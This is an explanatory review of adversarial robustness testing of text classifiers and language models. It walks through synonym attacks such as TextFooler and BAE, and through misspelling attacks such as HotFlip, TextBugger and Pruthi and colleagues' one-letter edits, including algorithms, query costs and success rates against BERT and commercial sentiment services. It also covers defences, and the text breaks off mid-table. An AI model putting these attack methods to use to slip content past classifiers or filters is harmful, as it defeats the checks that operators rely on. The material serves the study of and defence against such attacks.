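# Synonyms and typos as tests of language models, from BERT to large generative models

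## What a synonym or typo test measures

A synonym or typo test checks whether a language model keeps its answer after a change in wording or spelling that should not matter. A film review that calls the acting "superb" is still favourable if the reviewer writes "excellent" instead, or mistypes the word as "supreb". The tester gives the model both versions and compares the answers. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers ran many such tests on programs that sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, and found that changing a few words or letters often changed the category. Many of these programs used BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2018. Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to the large language models behind chatbots, which answer by generating text.

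### How BERT classifies and how a generative model answers

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage training procedure. The first stage, pretraining, uses about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, a token being a word or part of a word. It replaces most of them with a placeholder and adjusts the model's weights until the model predicts the missing tokens well from the text on both sides. It replaces a tenth of the chosen tokens with random ones instead, so pretraining includes some corrupted text, though not misspellings as such. A second exercise trains the model to tell whether one passage follows another. The resulting network has 110 million weights in the smaller version and 340 million in the larger, and is not yet trained for any particular task.

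Fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into an encoder classifier, which reads a whole text and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The developer puts a special classification token in front of every text, and the network computes a vector C for that token, drawing on the whole text. A new output layer holds a matrix W with one row of weights per label. The label probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Training on labelled examples adjusts both the new weights and the pretrained ones. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results from the pretrained model in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. Each task has its own fine-tuned copy, so any finding about "BERT" applies to BERT fine-tuned on a particular set of examples, and a weakness may come from either those examples or the pretraining.

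A generative model produces text one token at a time, each based only on the tokens before it, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. The user states the task in a prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, the prompt contains an instruction and zero to about a hundred solved examples, and the model's weights stay fixed. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes that generative models can also do a classifier's work, such as sentiment analysis. A tester can therefore give the same altered review to both kinds of model.

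Testing a generative model still differs from testing a classifier in ways that affect the results. With a classifier, the tester can misspell only the text to be classified, while a generative model's prompt may also have typos in the instruction, a solved example or an answer option. The tester has to decide what counts as the generative model's answer, since a reply in different words is not necessarily an error. The tester can search the reply for a label or compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option.

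### What a misspelling does to the input

With few exceptions, both kinds of model receive text as numbered tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with a number, and the model looks up a vector for each number. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) explains that developers derive the vocabulary from a sample of text, mainly by frequency, so common words get their own token and rarer words are split into pieces. A tokenizer built on web pages full of the typo "teh" may well have a token for it, while one built on edited prose probably doesn't.

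BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, and a misspelled word is usually not among them. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) changed "inspire" to "inspird", which BERT's tokenizer split into "ins", "pi" and "rd". In *Noisy Text Data* (2020), the typo "natuee", for "nature", became "nat", "ue" and "e", and "nat" is a word with an unrelated meaning (a supporter of a country's independence). A typo that a human reader sees as one wrong letter gives the model a different sequence of units, and the model has to recover the intended word from the context.

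Some typos do less damage. "Robustness" is split into "robust" and "ness", and the typo "robustnesss" only adds an "s" at the end. A few models process bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of using this kind of vocabulary, so one wrong letter changes only the part of the sequence where it occurs.

Synonym substitution replaces words with others meant to preserve the meaning. The new word is generally a familiar one whose tokens appeared many times in the model's training data, so the test measures whether the model treats it as equivalent to the old word in that sentence. A character-level perturbation inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters within words, which tests the tokenizer along with the model. There is no strong reason to expect a model that does well on one test to do well on the other.

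### Who chooses the edit, and how

A random perturbation is an edit that the tester picks at random, without regard to the model's answer. Applying such edits to many texts measures the model's average sensitivity. An adversarial perturbation is an edit that the tester finds by searching for one that makes the model err, which measures sensitivity near the worst case. Any such search is called an "attack", even when developers run it on their own model.

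In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) distinguish natural misspellings, which occur in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program generates. They add a hybrid class, in which a program inserts errors from lists of real ones. They concede that the boundary is not sharp, since a person could plausibly type almost anything a program generates. They also separate accidental misspellings from intentional ones, such as "wow" stretched over a whole line for emphasis, or "cl0sed" written for "closed" to get past a filter.

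These distinctions are separate from the one between random and adversarial edits. A spammer who writes "cl0sed" without testing it on the filter is acting deliberately, but has not searched for the filter's errors. Sun and colleagues used only slips that a hurried typist might make, such as hitting a neighbouring key, but in some of their tests they placed the slip in the word where it was likely to do the most harm.

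How well an attacker can search depends on what they can see of the model. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each token's vector would raise the model's error, and use them to find the most sensitive words. NIST calls this a white-box attack and gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason to study it. An attacker without the weights can still learn a good deal from the model's confidence scores. One method is to delete each word in turn, rank the words by how far each deletion lowers the probability of the correct label, and try replacements for the top-ranked words until the label changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses this method in its synonym attack, TextFooler.

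If the model returns only its answer, the attacker loses most of that guidance. An edit that lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 55% looks the same as one with no effect. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) therefore ranks this as the hardest setting for an attacker. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, add the blind attacker, who knows nothing about the model and can only make arbitrary changes, which usually work poorly. An attacker with little information can also fool a different model and reuse the altered texts on the target. Researchers call this transfer, and it works only to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

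Searching can also take many queries. Zang and colleagues cite a 2020 attack that used confidence scores and needed more than 2,000 queries on average for each altered text. A laboratory can easily run that many, but an outsider probably can't if the service charges for queries, limits them or monitors for odd patterns.

### The measures

Suppose a model correctly answers 900 of the 1,000 items on a test, and an attacker then finds edits that cause errors on 720 of those 900. Four figures describe the result.

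| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | correct answers on unaltered items ÷ all items | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| After-attack accuracy | answers still correct after the attack ÷ all items | 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18% |
| Attack success rate | correct answers that the attack flips ÷ answers correct at the start | 720 ÷ 900 = 80% |
| Relative drop | (clean accuracy − accuracy after the edits) ÷ clean accuracy | (90 − 18) ÷ 90 = 80% |

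After-attack accuracy depends on both the model's original accuracy and the share of its correct answers that the attack turns wrong. A weaker model that starts with 600 correct answers and loses 420 also ends at 18%, but the attack success rate against it is 70% rather than 80%.

The relative drop equals the attack success rate here only because the attacker left the 100 wrong answers alone. Random edits are applied to every item, and some turn a wrong answer into a right one. If random typos make 50 of the 900 correct answers wrong and 20 of the 100 wrong answers right, accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, a relative drop of about 3%, although 70 answers have changed between right and wrong. The drop can also be negative, as Altıntaş and colleagues report in a few cases.

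Studies also differ in the number they divide by. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a study of attacks on models that pick from a list of options, counts only the items that the model gets right in their original form, because an attack can't cause an error that the model already makes. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides the wrong answers by the total number of adversarial examples. If those examples include altered versions of all 1,000 items and the 100 wrong answers stay wrong, the same attack scores 82% instead of 80%. The difference is small for a good model but grows as accuracy on the unaltered items falls.

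All of these figures assume that the examples are valid, meaning that people would still give the altered texts their original labels. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that two prominent synonym attacks often changed the meaning of the text.

### Why an average says little about the worst case

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of erring on any single misspelled variant of an item. A test that uses one random variant per item will measure an error rate of about 2%. An attacker who can try 50 variants per item needs the model to err on only one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the model answers all 50 correctly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the attacker succeeds on about 64% of items. Against the same model, the attacker would succeed on about 18% of items with 10 tries and 98% with 200.

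The variants of one item probably don't fail independently, since they share nearly all their words. An average failure rate of 2% could mean that 2% of the items fail on every variant and the rest never fail, in which case the attacker succeeds on 2% of items however many variants he tries. The same average could also arise if each item had exactly one bad variant among its 50, and then an attacker who tries all 50 would succeed on every item. A random test therefore can't replace an adversarial one unless the tester also knows how the failures cluster, and an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries. The attack success rate can also understate the true worst case, because a better search might find errors that the attacker missed.

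Sun and colleagues' results show how large the gap can be for one model. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it was 92.9% accurate without typos. With one typo per sentence, accuracy was 86.1% when they picked the word at random and 69.0% when they used gradients to pick the most influential word. Even the 86.1% may not be a pure average. Their published algorithm tries several misspellings of the chosen word and stops as soon as one changes the label, so perhaps only the choice of word was random. Such a search could also explain why accuracy fell to 39.3% with ten typos in random words, since random typos alone are unlikely to push accuracy below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

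*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it isolates the effect of searching for damaging edits from the effect of their number and position. The study replaced up to 5% of the tokens in passages of text, once with tokens selected by a gradient search and once with random tokens at the same positions. For GPT-2, a 2019 model, the average error in predicting the next token (the negative log-likelihood, where higher is worse) rose from 3.92 on clean text to 4.81 with random tokens and 5.38 with selected ones. The selected tokens did more harm than the random ones in all six small generative models tested. However, the replacements were arbitrary tokens rather than synonyms or typos, and the study measured prediction error rather than accuracy on a task.

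Comparisons between BERT and later models are rarely well matched. A fine-tuned classifier from 2019 and a chatbot from 2025 differ in size, training data, tokenizer and the way they give an answer, and researchers have often changed the test as well. Some researchers have begun to build models that differ in only one respect. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides pairs of encoder and generative models with the same training data and recipe, and Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. Most of the evidence lacks such controls, so a result could be due to BERT's particular training and tokenizer, or to the test's search and choice of edits, or it could hold for language models generally.

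## TextFooler: replacing words with near-synonyms

TextFooler is a program that replaces words in a text with near-synonyms until a classifier gives the wrong label. It needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores. When Jin and colleagues released it in 2019, hardly anyone had attacked BERT on text classification. The developers of later synonym attacks compared their methods with TextFooler.

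### How the algorithm works

TextFooler first scores each word by how far deleting it lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. If X is the text, w a word in it, Y the correct label and F_Y(X) the confidence in that label, the importance score is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If the deletion changes the predicted label to some other label Z, the score also includes the rise in confidence in Z:

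I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)] + [F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X)].

With only two labels, the confidences add up to one, so the two brackets are equal and such a word counts double. A GitHub user pointed out that the released program replaces the word with a placeholder for an unknown word, whereas the paper says it deletes the word. The reply was that both versions gave similar results.

The program sorts the words by score and drops stop words, common function words such as "the" and "when". The stop-word list in the released code includes "not" and "no", so the attack can't reverse a sentence's meaning by replacing them.

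The program starts with the highest-scoring word and looks for replacements in a word embedding, a table that gives every word a vector. Jin and colleagues chose an embedding that other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. The program takes up to 50 of the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7 (the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles). It keeps the candidates that are the same part of speech as the original and tries each in the sentence. It then uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, to discard candidates that move the sentence too far from its previous meaning.

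The classifier labels each surviving version. If any get a wrong label, the program picks the one among them with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier replacement, and it fails if it runs out of words to replace.

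TextFooler's released code departs from the paper's description in ways that affect how close the replacements are in meaning. *TextAttack* (2020) presents a software library that reimplements published attacks. According to comments in its version of TextFooler, the original code accepts words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, which allows looser synonyms. Another error makes the sentence check stricter. The similarity of two sentences should be 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between their vectors, so a minimum of 0.5 would allow angles up to 90 degrees. The code omits the division by π, which lowers the limit to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The check also covers a window of only 15 words and compares each version with the previous one rather than the original, so small changes in meaning can add up over many replacements.

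### An illustration

This example is invented, including the numbers. Suppose a classifier is 96% confident that "A charming film with a clever script" is a positive review. TextFooler deletes each word and gets these scores for the words that are not stop words:

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 71% | 0.25 |
| clever | 84% | 0.12 |
| script | 94% | 0.02 |
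| film | 95% | 0.01 |

The embedding's candidates to replace "charming" are "delightful", "lovely", "quaint", "seductive" and "charm". The part-of-speech filter removes "charm" and the sentence filter removes "seductive". The classifier's confidence in the original label is 96% with "delightful", 93% with "lovely" and 62% with "quaint". None of them flips the label, so the program keeps "quaint" and goes on to "clever". Replacing "clever" with "smart" lowers the confidence to 58%, "crafty" lowers it to 44% and "cunning" to 37%. Both "crafty" and "cunning" flip the label, and the program picks "crafty" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original meaning, although "cunning" lowers the confidence further.

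The result is "A quaint film with a crafty script", which the classifier labels negative. The attack changed two of the seven words and took 14 queries: one for the original review, seven for the deletions and six for the candidates. Most readers would probably still call the review favourable, though less so than the original.

### Results against BERT and older networks

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT separately on each dataset and attacked it on 1,000 randomly chosen test items. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains customer reviews. The AG News task is to choose one of four news topics, and the Fake News task is to decide whether an article is genuine.

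| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake News | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The calculated attack success rate ranges from 80% on Fake News to 93% on Yelp. (The paper's running text gives slightly different accuracy figures for Yelp, a fall from 95.6% to 6.8%.) Multiplying the share of words changed by the average text length gives about three changed words for a sentence from MR, 13 for an IMDB review and more than 100 for a news article. Accuracy stayed highest on Fake News because the attack easily made genuine articles look fake but had much more trouble making fake ones look genuine.

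BERT did even worse on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% after an average of 60 queries. The attack changed 18.5% of the words in the second sentence, or only one or two, since these sentences average eight words. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 9.6% on one test set and from 82.1% to 8.3% on another.

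Jin and colleagues also attacked older networks that use ready-made word vectors but lack pretraining like BERT's. On IMDB, the accuracy of a convolutional network, which looks at a few neighbouring words at a time, fell from 89.2% to 0.0%, and that of an LSTM, which reads a text in sequence, fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. BERT kept a higher after-attack accuracy than both on all five classification datasets and took more queries to fool. The advantage was small, however, and on SNLI an older network called ESIM ended at 5.1%, slightly above BERT.

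### The paper's own check of meaning

Jin and colleagues asked people to judge 100 adversarial examples from MR and 100 from SNLI. Two native English speakers did each task. They rated the grammar of a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave each sentence a label. They also judged whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous.

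| Question | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, original sentences | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar, altered sentences | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Same label for original and altered sentence | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity (similar = 1, ambiguous = 0.5, dissimilar = 0) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

By these figures, most of the SNLI examples count as valid. Even if every sentence behind the 15% disagreement were invalid, the attack would still have caused valid errors on roughly 73% of the test items. But the MR examples came from the attack on the LSTM, so there is no direct check of the film reviews that fooled BERT, which required slightly more word changes. Later raters, who saw individual replacements and answered more pointed questions, judged the attack much less favourably.

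The paper also lists typical failures. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", which is ungrammatical and uses a synonym for the wrong sense of "show". Some failures depend on the task. Changing "kid" to "girl" hardly matters in a film review, but it can matter when the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence mentions only a kid, it doesn't follow that a girl is running, so the model would be right to change its answer.

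The sentence filter blocked some of the odder replacements. For "melrose place", a reference to a television series, the attack produced "melrose spot" with the filter and "melrose mise" without it. But removing the filter lowered BERT's after-attack accuracy only from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, so most of the attack's success did not depend on replacements the filter would have blocked.

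### Related synonym attacks

Other synonym attacks differ from TextFooler in where the candidate words come from, how the program searches and which candidates it rejects.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a genetic attack that keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a text. In each round, the versions that most raise the model's confidence in the wrong label are the most likely to become parents. The program combines two parents by picking each word from one or the other at random, then replaces one more word. It runs for at most 20 rounds. Candidate replacements come from the eight nearest words in an adjusted embedding, and a language model narrows them to the four that best fit the context. With at most 20% of words changed, the attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly, compared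 with 52% for a greedy search using the same replacement step. Twenty volunteers gave the original label in 92.3% of their responses, but they rated the similarity of the original and altered texts at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. It multiplies that drop by a weight for how much the original word mattered, then replaces words in order of the product. PWWS also swaps names and other entities for ones of the same type that are common in texts with a different label. These swaps can change the meaning of the text. In one negative review,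 PWWS replaced the rating "1/10" with "7", and the classifier understandably changed its label to positive.

An embedding or a dictionary gives the same candidates for a word in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT's pretraining task to find words that fit the context. A copy of BERT without fine-tuning predicts the most probable words for each position in the text, and the attack tries these on the fine-tuned model. The attack doesn't mask the original word, because from "I like the" and a gap, BERT could predict "dog" as easily as "cat". BERT's predictions don't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so the attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms when it targets sentiment classifiers.

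Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) introduced BAE, an attack that masks the original word and uses BERT to predict replacements. BERT may therefore predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good", so the attack relies on a part-of-speech filter and a high minimum sentence similarity. BAE can also insert new words. On MR, replacement alone lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, and replacement combined with insertion lowered it to 19.2%.

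Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four of these attacks, but not the genetic attack, on the same fine-tuned BERT models, using 1,000 test items each from AG News and Yelp. The last column shows their results, from *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*.

| Attack | Candidate words | Search | Main restrictions | Attack success rate on BERT (AG News / Yelp) |
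|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Neighbours in an adjusted embedding | Population of altered texts | Fit with context; share of words changed | Not tested |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms, entities | Greedy, by importance and damage | None beyond the choice of candidates | 65.0% / 92.2% |
| TextFooler | 50 neighbours in an adjusted embedding | Greedy, by deletion score | Word and sentence similarity, part of speech | 85.0% / 90.5% |
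| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions, original word visible | Greedy, by masking score | Low minimum sentence similarity; at most 40% of words changed | 79.4% / 93.5% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions, original word hidden | Greedy, by deletion score | High minimum sentence similarity, part of speech | 14.3% / 31.5% |

BERT-Attack and BAE draw candidate words from similar sources, yet BERT-Attack succeeded more than five times as often on AG News. Hauser and colleagues point to the minimum sentence similarity each attack requires, a cosine of 0.2 for BERT-Attack and 0.936 for BAE. An attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on how much change the attacker permits. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler on MR, BERT's accuracy under attack was 30.7%, compared with 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' original run. The average sentence similarity was 0.90 in the later run and 0.65 in the original,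 which suggests that Garg and Ramakrishnan used a stricter filter.

### What the attack needs

The number of queries TextFooler makes grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, at between two and eight per word. Attacking 1,000 Fake News articles took about 4.4 million queries, or 4,403 per article. A later attack by Li and colleagues needed 454 queries and 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 1,134 queries and 42 seconds for TextFooler and about 6,500 queries and 43 minutes for the genetic attack.

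The attack also needs confidence scores, both to rank the words and to choose a replacement when no candidate flips the label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* describes a method that doesn't need these scores. This method replaces randomly chosen words, up to 30% of the text, with synonyms until the label is wrong. It then restores original words as long as the label stays wrong, and refines the result with a genetic search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) also uses a genetic search for synonyms and tries to replace as few words as possible.

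### Does BERT rely on single cue words?

Jin and colleagues suggest that a few keywords largely determine BERT's answers. To test this, they replaced randomly selected words instead of the highest-scoring ones, keeping the share of changed words and the method of choosing replacements the same. BERT's accuracy was much higher with random selection, at 68.3% on MR, 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 11.5%, 12.5% and 4.0% under the full attack.

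Replacing a single word can sometimes change a model's answer. *TextAttack* gives an example in which replacing "perfect" with "spotless" reversed the answer of a BERT sentiment classifier. Ren and colleagues changed an LSTM's classification of a review from positive to negative by replacing "fantastic" with "tremendous". A person who knows both words would hardly change their mind about the review, so in these cases the models seem to have learned more about one word than about its near-synonym.

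Other results complicate this explanation. Li and colleagues changed the order in which BERT-Attack replaces words on MultiNLI, where BERT's clean accuracy was 85.1%. Accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when the order was random, and 27.2% when it started with the least important words. Starting with the least important words meant changing 15.0% of the words, compared with 8.8% when starting with the most important, but the attack still succeeded on most items. In one of their examples, the classification of a negative film review changed to positive when "story" was replaced with "plot", though neither word expresses an opinion. A word can have little effect when it is removed and still cause an error when a particular substitute replaces it.

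Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020) tested in *FireBERT* whether the errors are common to BERT models or specific to one fine-tuned copy. They generated adversarial examples against the models that Jin and colleagues had released, then fine-tuned a new BERT on the original data. On the altered IMDB reviews, the released model was 0.2% accurate and the new one 82.7%. On MultiNLI, the figures were 2.9% and 50.1%. If both copies had relied on the same cue words to the same degree, the new one should have failed far more often. The attack stops as soon as the model's predicted label changes, so many of its examples probably lie just past that model's boundary between labels, where a model with a slightly different boundary can still classify them correctly.

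A new search can still fool a newly trained copy of a model, as Hauser and colleagues' success rates against their own BERT models show. In Jin and colleagues' tests, training on known adversarial examples raised BERT's after-attack accuracy only slightly, from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. When Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to their LSTM's training data, the model learned to classify almost all of those reviews correctly but was no harder to fool with new ones.

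## One changed letter: misspellings against BERT

TextFooler had to replace about three words to make BERT misjudge a typical sentence from a film review. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton found in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) that changing a single letter often had the same effect. Other researchers had already attacked older networks this way.

### Earlier attacks on letters

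Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. HotFlip is a white-box attack. For each position in the text, it estimates how much the classifier's error J would rise if letter b replaced letter a:

estimated rise = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

Here x_a and x_b are the inputs that represent the two letters at that position. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimate for every possible replacement, whereas testing the replacements directly would take a query for each. To combine several changes, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising sets of edits at each step. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the network's label for an article about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the network give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence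 on more than 90% of the articles.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, an attack that doesn't need the target model's weights. Many networks of the time had a fixed dictionary of whole words and treated every other word as the same "unknown" word, so misspelling a word had much the same effect as deleting it. DeepWordBug lowered an LSTM's accuracy on AG News from 90.5% to 24.8% with up to 30 letter edits, each in a different word, which is a generous limit for articles that average 41 words. Misspelling random words instead lowered accuracy only to 89.3%.

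*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) attacked commercial services. For each important word, it tries five changes and keeps the most damaging. It can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a character with a lookalike or a nearby key, or replace the whole word with a similar one. On IMDB reviews, its success rate was 100% against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services and 70.1% against Google's. It changed fewer than 6% of the words in each case, and people gave 94.9% of a sample of altered texts their original label.

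Random errors can also do great harm if there are enough of them. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, misspelled German sentences and had character-based systems translate them into English. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human one from 0 to 100. One system's score fell from 34.8 to 9.3 when every word of at least four letters had two inner letters swapped, and to 14.0 when about 40% of the words were replaced with human misspellings. In a follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on artificial errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU score lost to human ones.

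### Pruthi and colleagues' attack

Pruthi and colleagues allowed four edits: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding a letter, and replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard. They did not change the first or last letter of a word, and they left stop words and words of fewer than four letters alone. These rules come from psychological studies in which people could read words with jumbled inner letters. Belinkov and Bisk, who reviewed some of the same research, saw no evidence that the first and last letters must stay in place for people to understand a text. The rules therefore probably exclude many typos that readers could understand.

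For one-edit attacks, the program tries every permitted edit in every permitted word until the label changes, so a failed search means that no such edit exists. Trying every pair of edits would take far longer, so the two-edit attack is greedy. It keeps the single edit that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability, then tries every permitted edit in the remaining words. This can miss a successful pair, so accuracy under the best two-edit attack may be lower than the reported figure.

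Pruthi and colleagues tested four classifiers on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. Three were LSTMs that read words, characters or both. The fourth was a fine-tuned BERT. All the edits in this table were adversarial.

| Model | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits | Attack success rate, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
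| LSTM, words only | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% | 26% |
| LSTM, words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% | 30% |
| LSTM, characters only | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% | 54% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 49% |

BERT was the most accurate model on clean text, but after one edit it was less accurate than the two LSTMs that read whole words. On paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT's accuracy on 200 sentence pairs fell from 89% to 60% with one edit and 31% with two.

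Most of the altered reviews seem to be valid examples. In a small check, 48 of 50 reviews that had fooled a model still expressed their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

### Why word pieces gave the attacker more options

One might expect BERT to handle typos better than a model that reads only whole words, because some pieces of a misspelled word may still point to the intended one, while a whole-word model cannot use any part of it.

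But the word-only model also gives the attacker very few options. The word "beautiful", for example, has seven inner letters, so the rules allow six swaps, seven drops and, if the attacker can insert any of the 26 letters, about 200 distinct additions. A word-only model reads nearly all of these misspellings as the same "unknown" word. If it still gives the right label when "beautiful" is replaced by "unknown", almost every attack that misspells "beautiful" will fail. BERT receives a different sequence of tokens for nearly every misspelling, so the attacker has about 200 separate chances to cause an error.

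The results for each kind of edit fit this explanation, since edits with more possible variants did more damage. With one adversarial edit, BERT's accuracy was 64.1% for swaps, 59.2% for drops, 54.3% for keyboard replacements and 46.2% for additions. But when Gao and colleagues used DeepWordBug against a word-only LSTM, they found little difference between kinds of edit, because nearly all of them produced the same "unknown" word.

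### Keyboard slips and the words they hit

Sun and colleagues also attacked BERT on SST, but one typo in the most influential word lowered its accuracy only to 69.0%, compared with 45.8% in Pruthi and colleagues' test. Much of the gap is probably due to Sun and colleagues' narrower search, which tried misspellings of only that word. The two BERT models were also trained on somewhat different data.

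The choice of word mattered a great deal. When Sun and colleagues put the typos in the least influential words, BERT was still 91.7% accurate with one typo and 83.9% accurate with ten. In their tests, mistyped characters, such as "0wn" for "own", did the most harm. Insertions did the least, perhaps because some only double a letter, which may leave most of the tokens intact. Pruthi and colleagues found insertions the most harmful, probably because their program tried so many of them.

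Sun and colleagues also gave ten people three seconds per sentence to spot typos. People noticed something wrong in about 21 of 100 sentences when each had four typos in the words that mattered most to BERT, and in about 39 when the typos were in the words that mattered least. A typo in a very common word, such as "ut's" for "it's", stands out to a reader but may not affect the classifier. Quick proofreading would miss many of the most damaging typos.

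Question answering was more fragile than sentiment analysis. On SQuAD, where the model must find the answer to a question in a passage, Sun and colleagues put one typo in the question. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 80.4% to 23.6% when the typo was in the most influential word, to 35.6% when it was in a random word, and to 41.8% when it was in the least influential word. A question is short, so the model may have little other text from which to recover the damaged word.

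### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues defend the classifier by putting a second model, a word recogniser, in front of it. The recogniser predicts the intended word at each position in the misspelled sentence, and the classifier receives the corrected sentence.

The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. It also uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews whose words they had corrupted with the same four kinds of edit.

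Its vocabulary is limited to 10,000 words, so it often predicts "unknown" for rare words. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways to handle these cases:

- **Pass-through** gives the classifier the word as typed, including any misspelling.
- **Neutral word** replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- **Background model** consults another recogniser, which knows about 78,000 words from a larger set of film reviews.

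The background model made the fewest mistakes, getting 6.9% of words wrong when the test mixed all four edits, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for the neutral word. Yet BERT was more robust with the neutral word. Pruthi and colleagues introduced a measure called sensitivity to explain this.

### Measuring sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of misspelled versions of a sentence that still give the classifier different inputs after the recogniser has processed them. Let s′₁ to s′ₙ be the misspelled versions of a sentence s, W the recogniser, and V the step that turns its output into the classifier's numbered inputs. If u counts the distinct results, then

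S = average over sentences of u(V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))) ÷ n.

Suppose an attacker tries five misspellings of "charming", and the recogniser corrects three of them but predicts "unknown" for the other two. (The recogniser's answers are invented.)

| Misspelling | Recogniser's prediction | Output with pass-through | Output with neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| chraming | charming | charming | charming |
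| charmng | charming | charming | charming |
| charmimg | charming | charming | charming |
| chrming | unknown | chrming | a |
| chafrming | unknown | chafrming | a |

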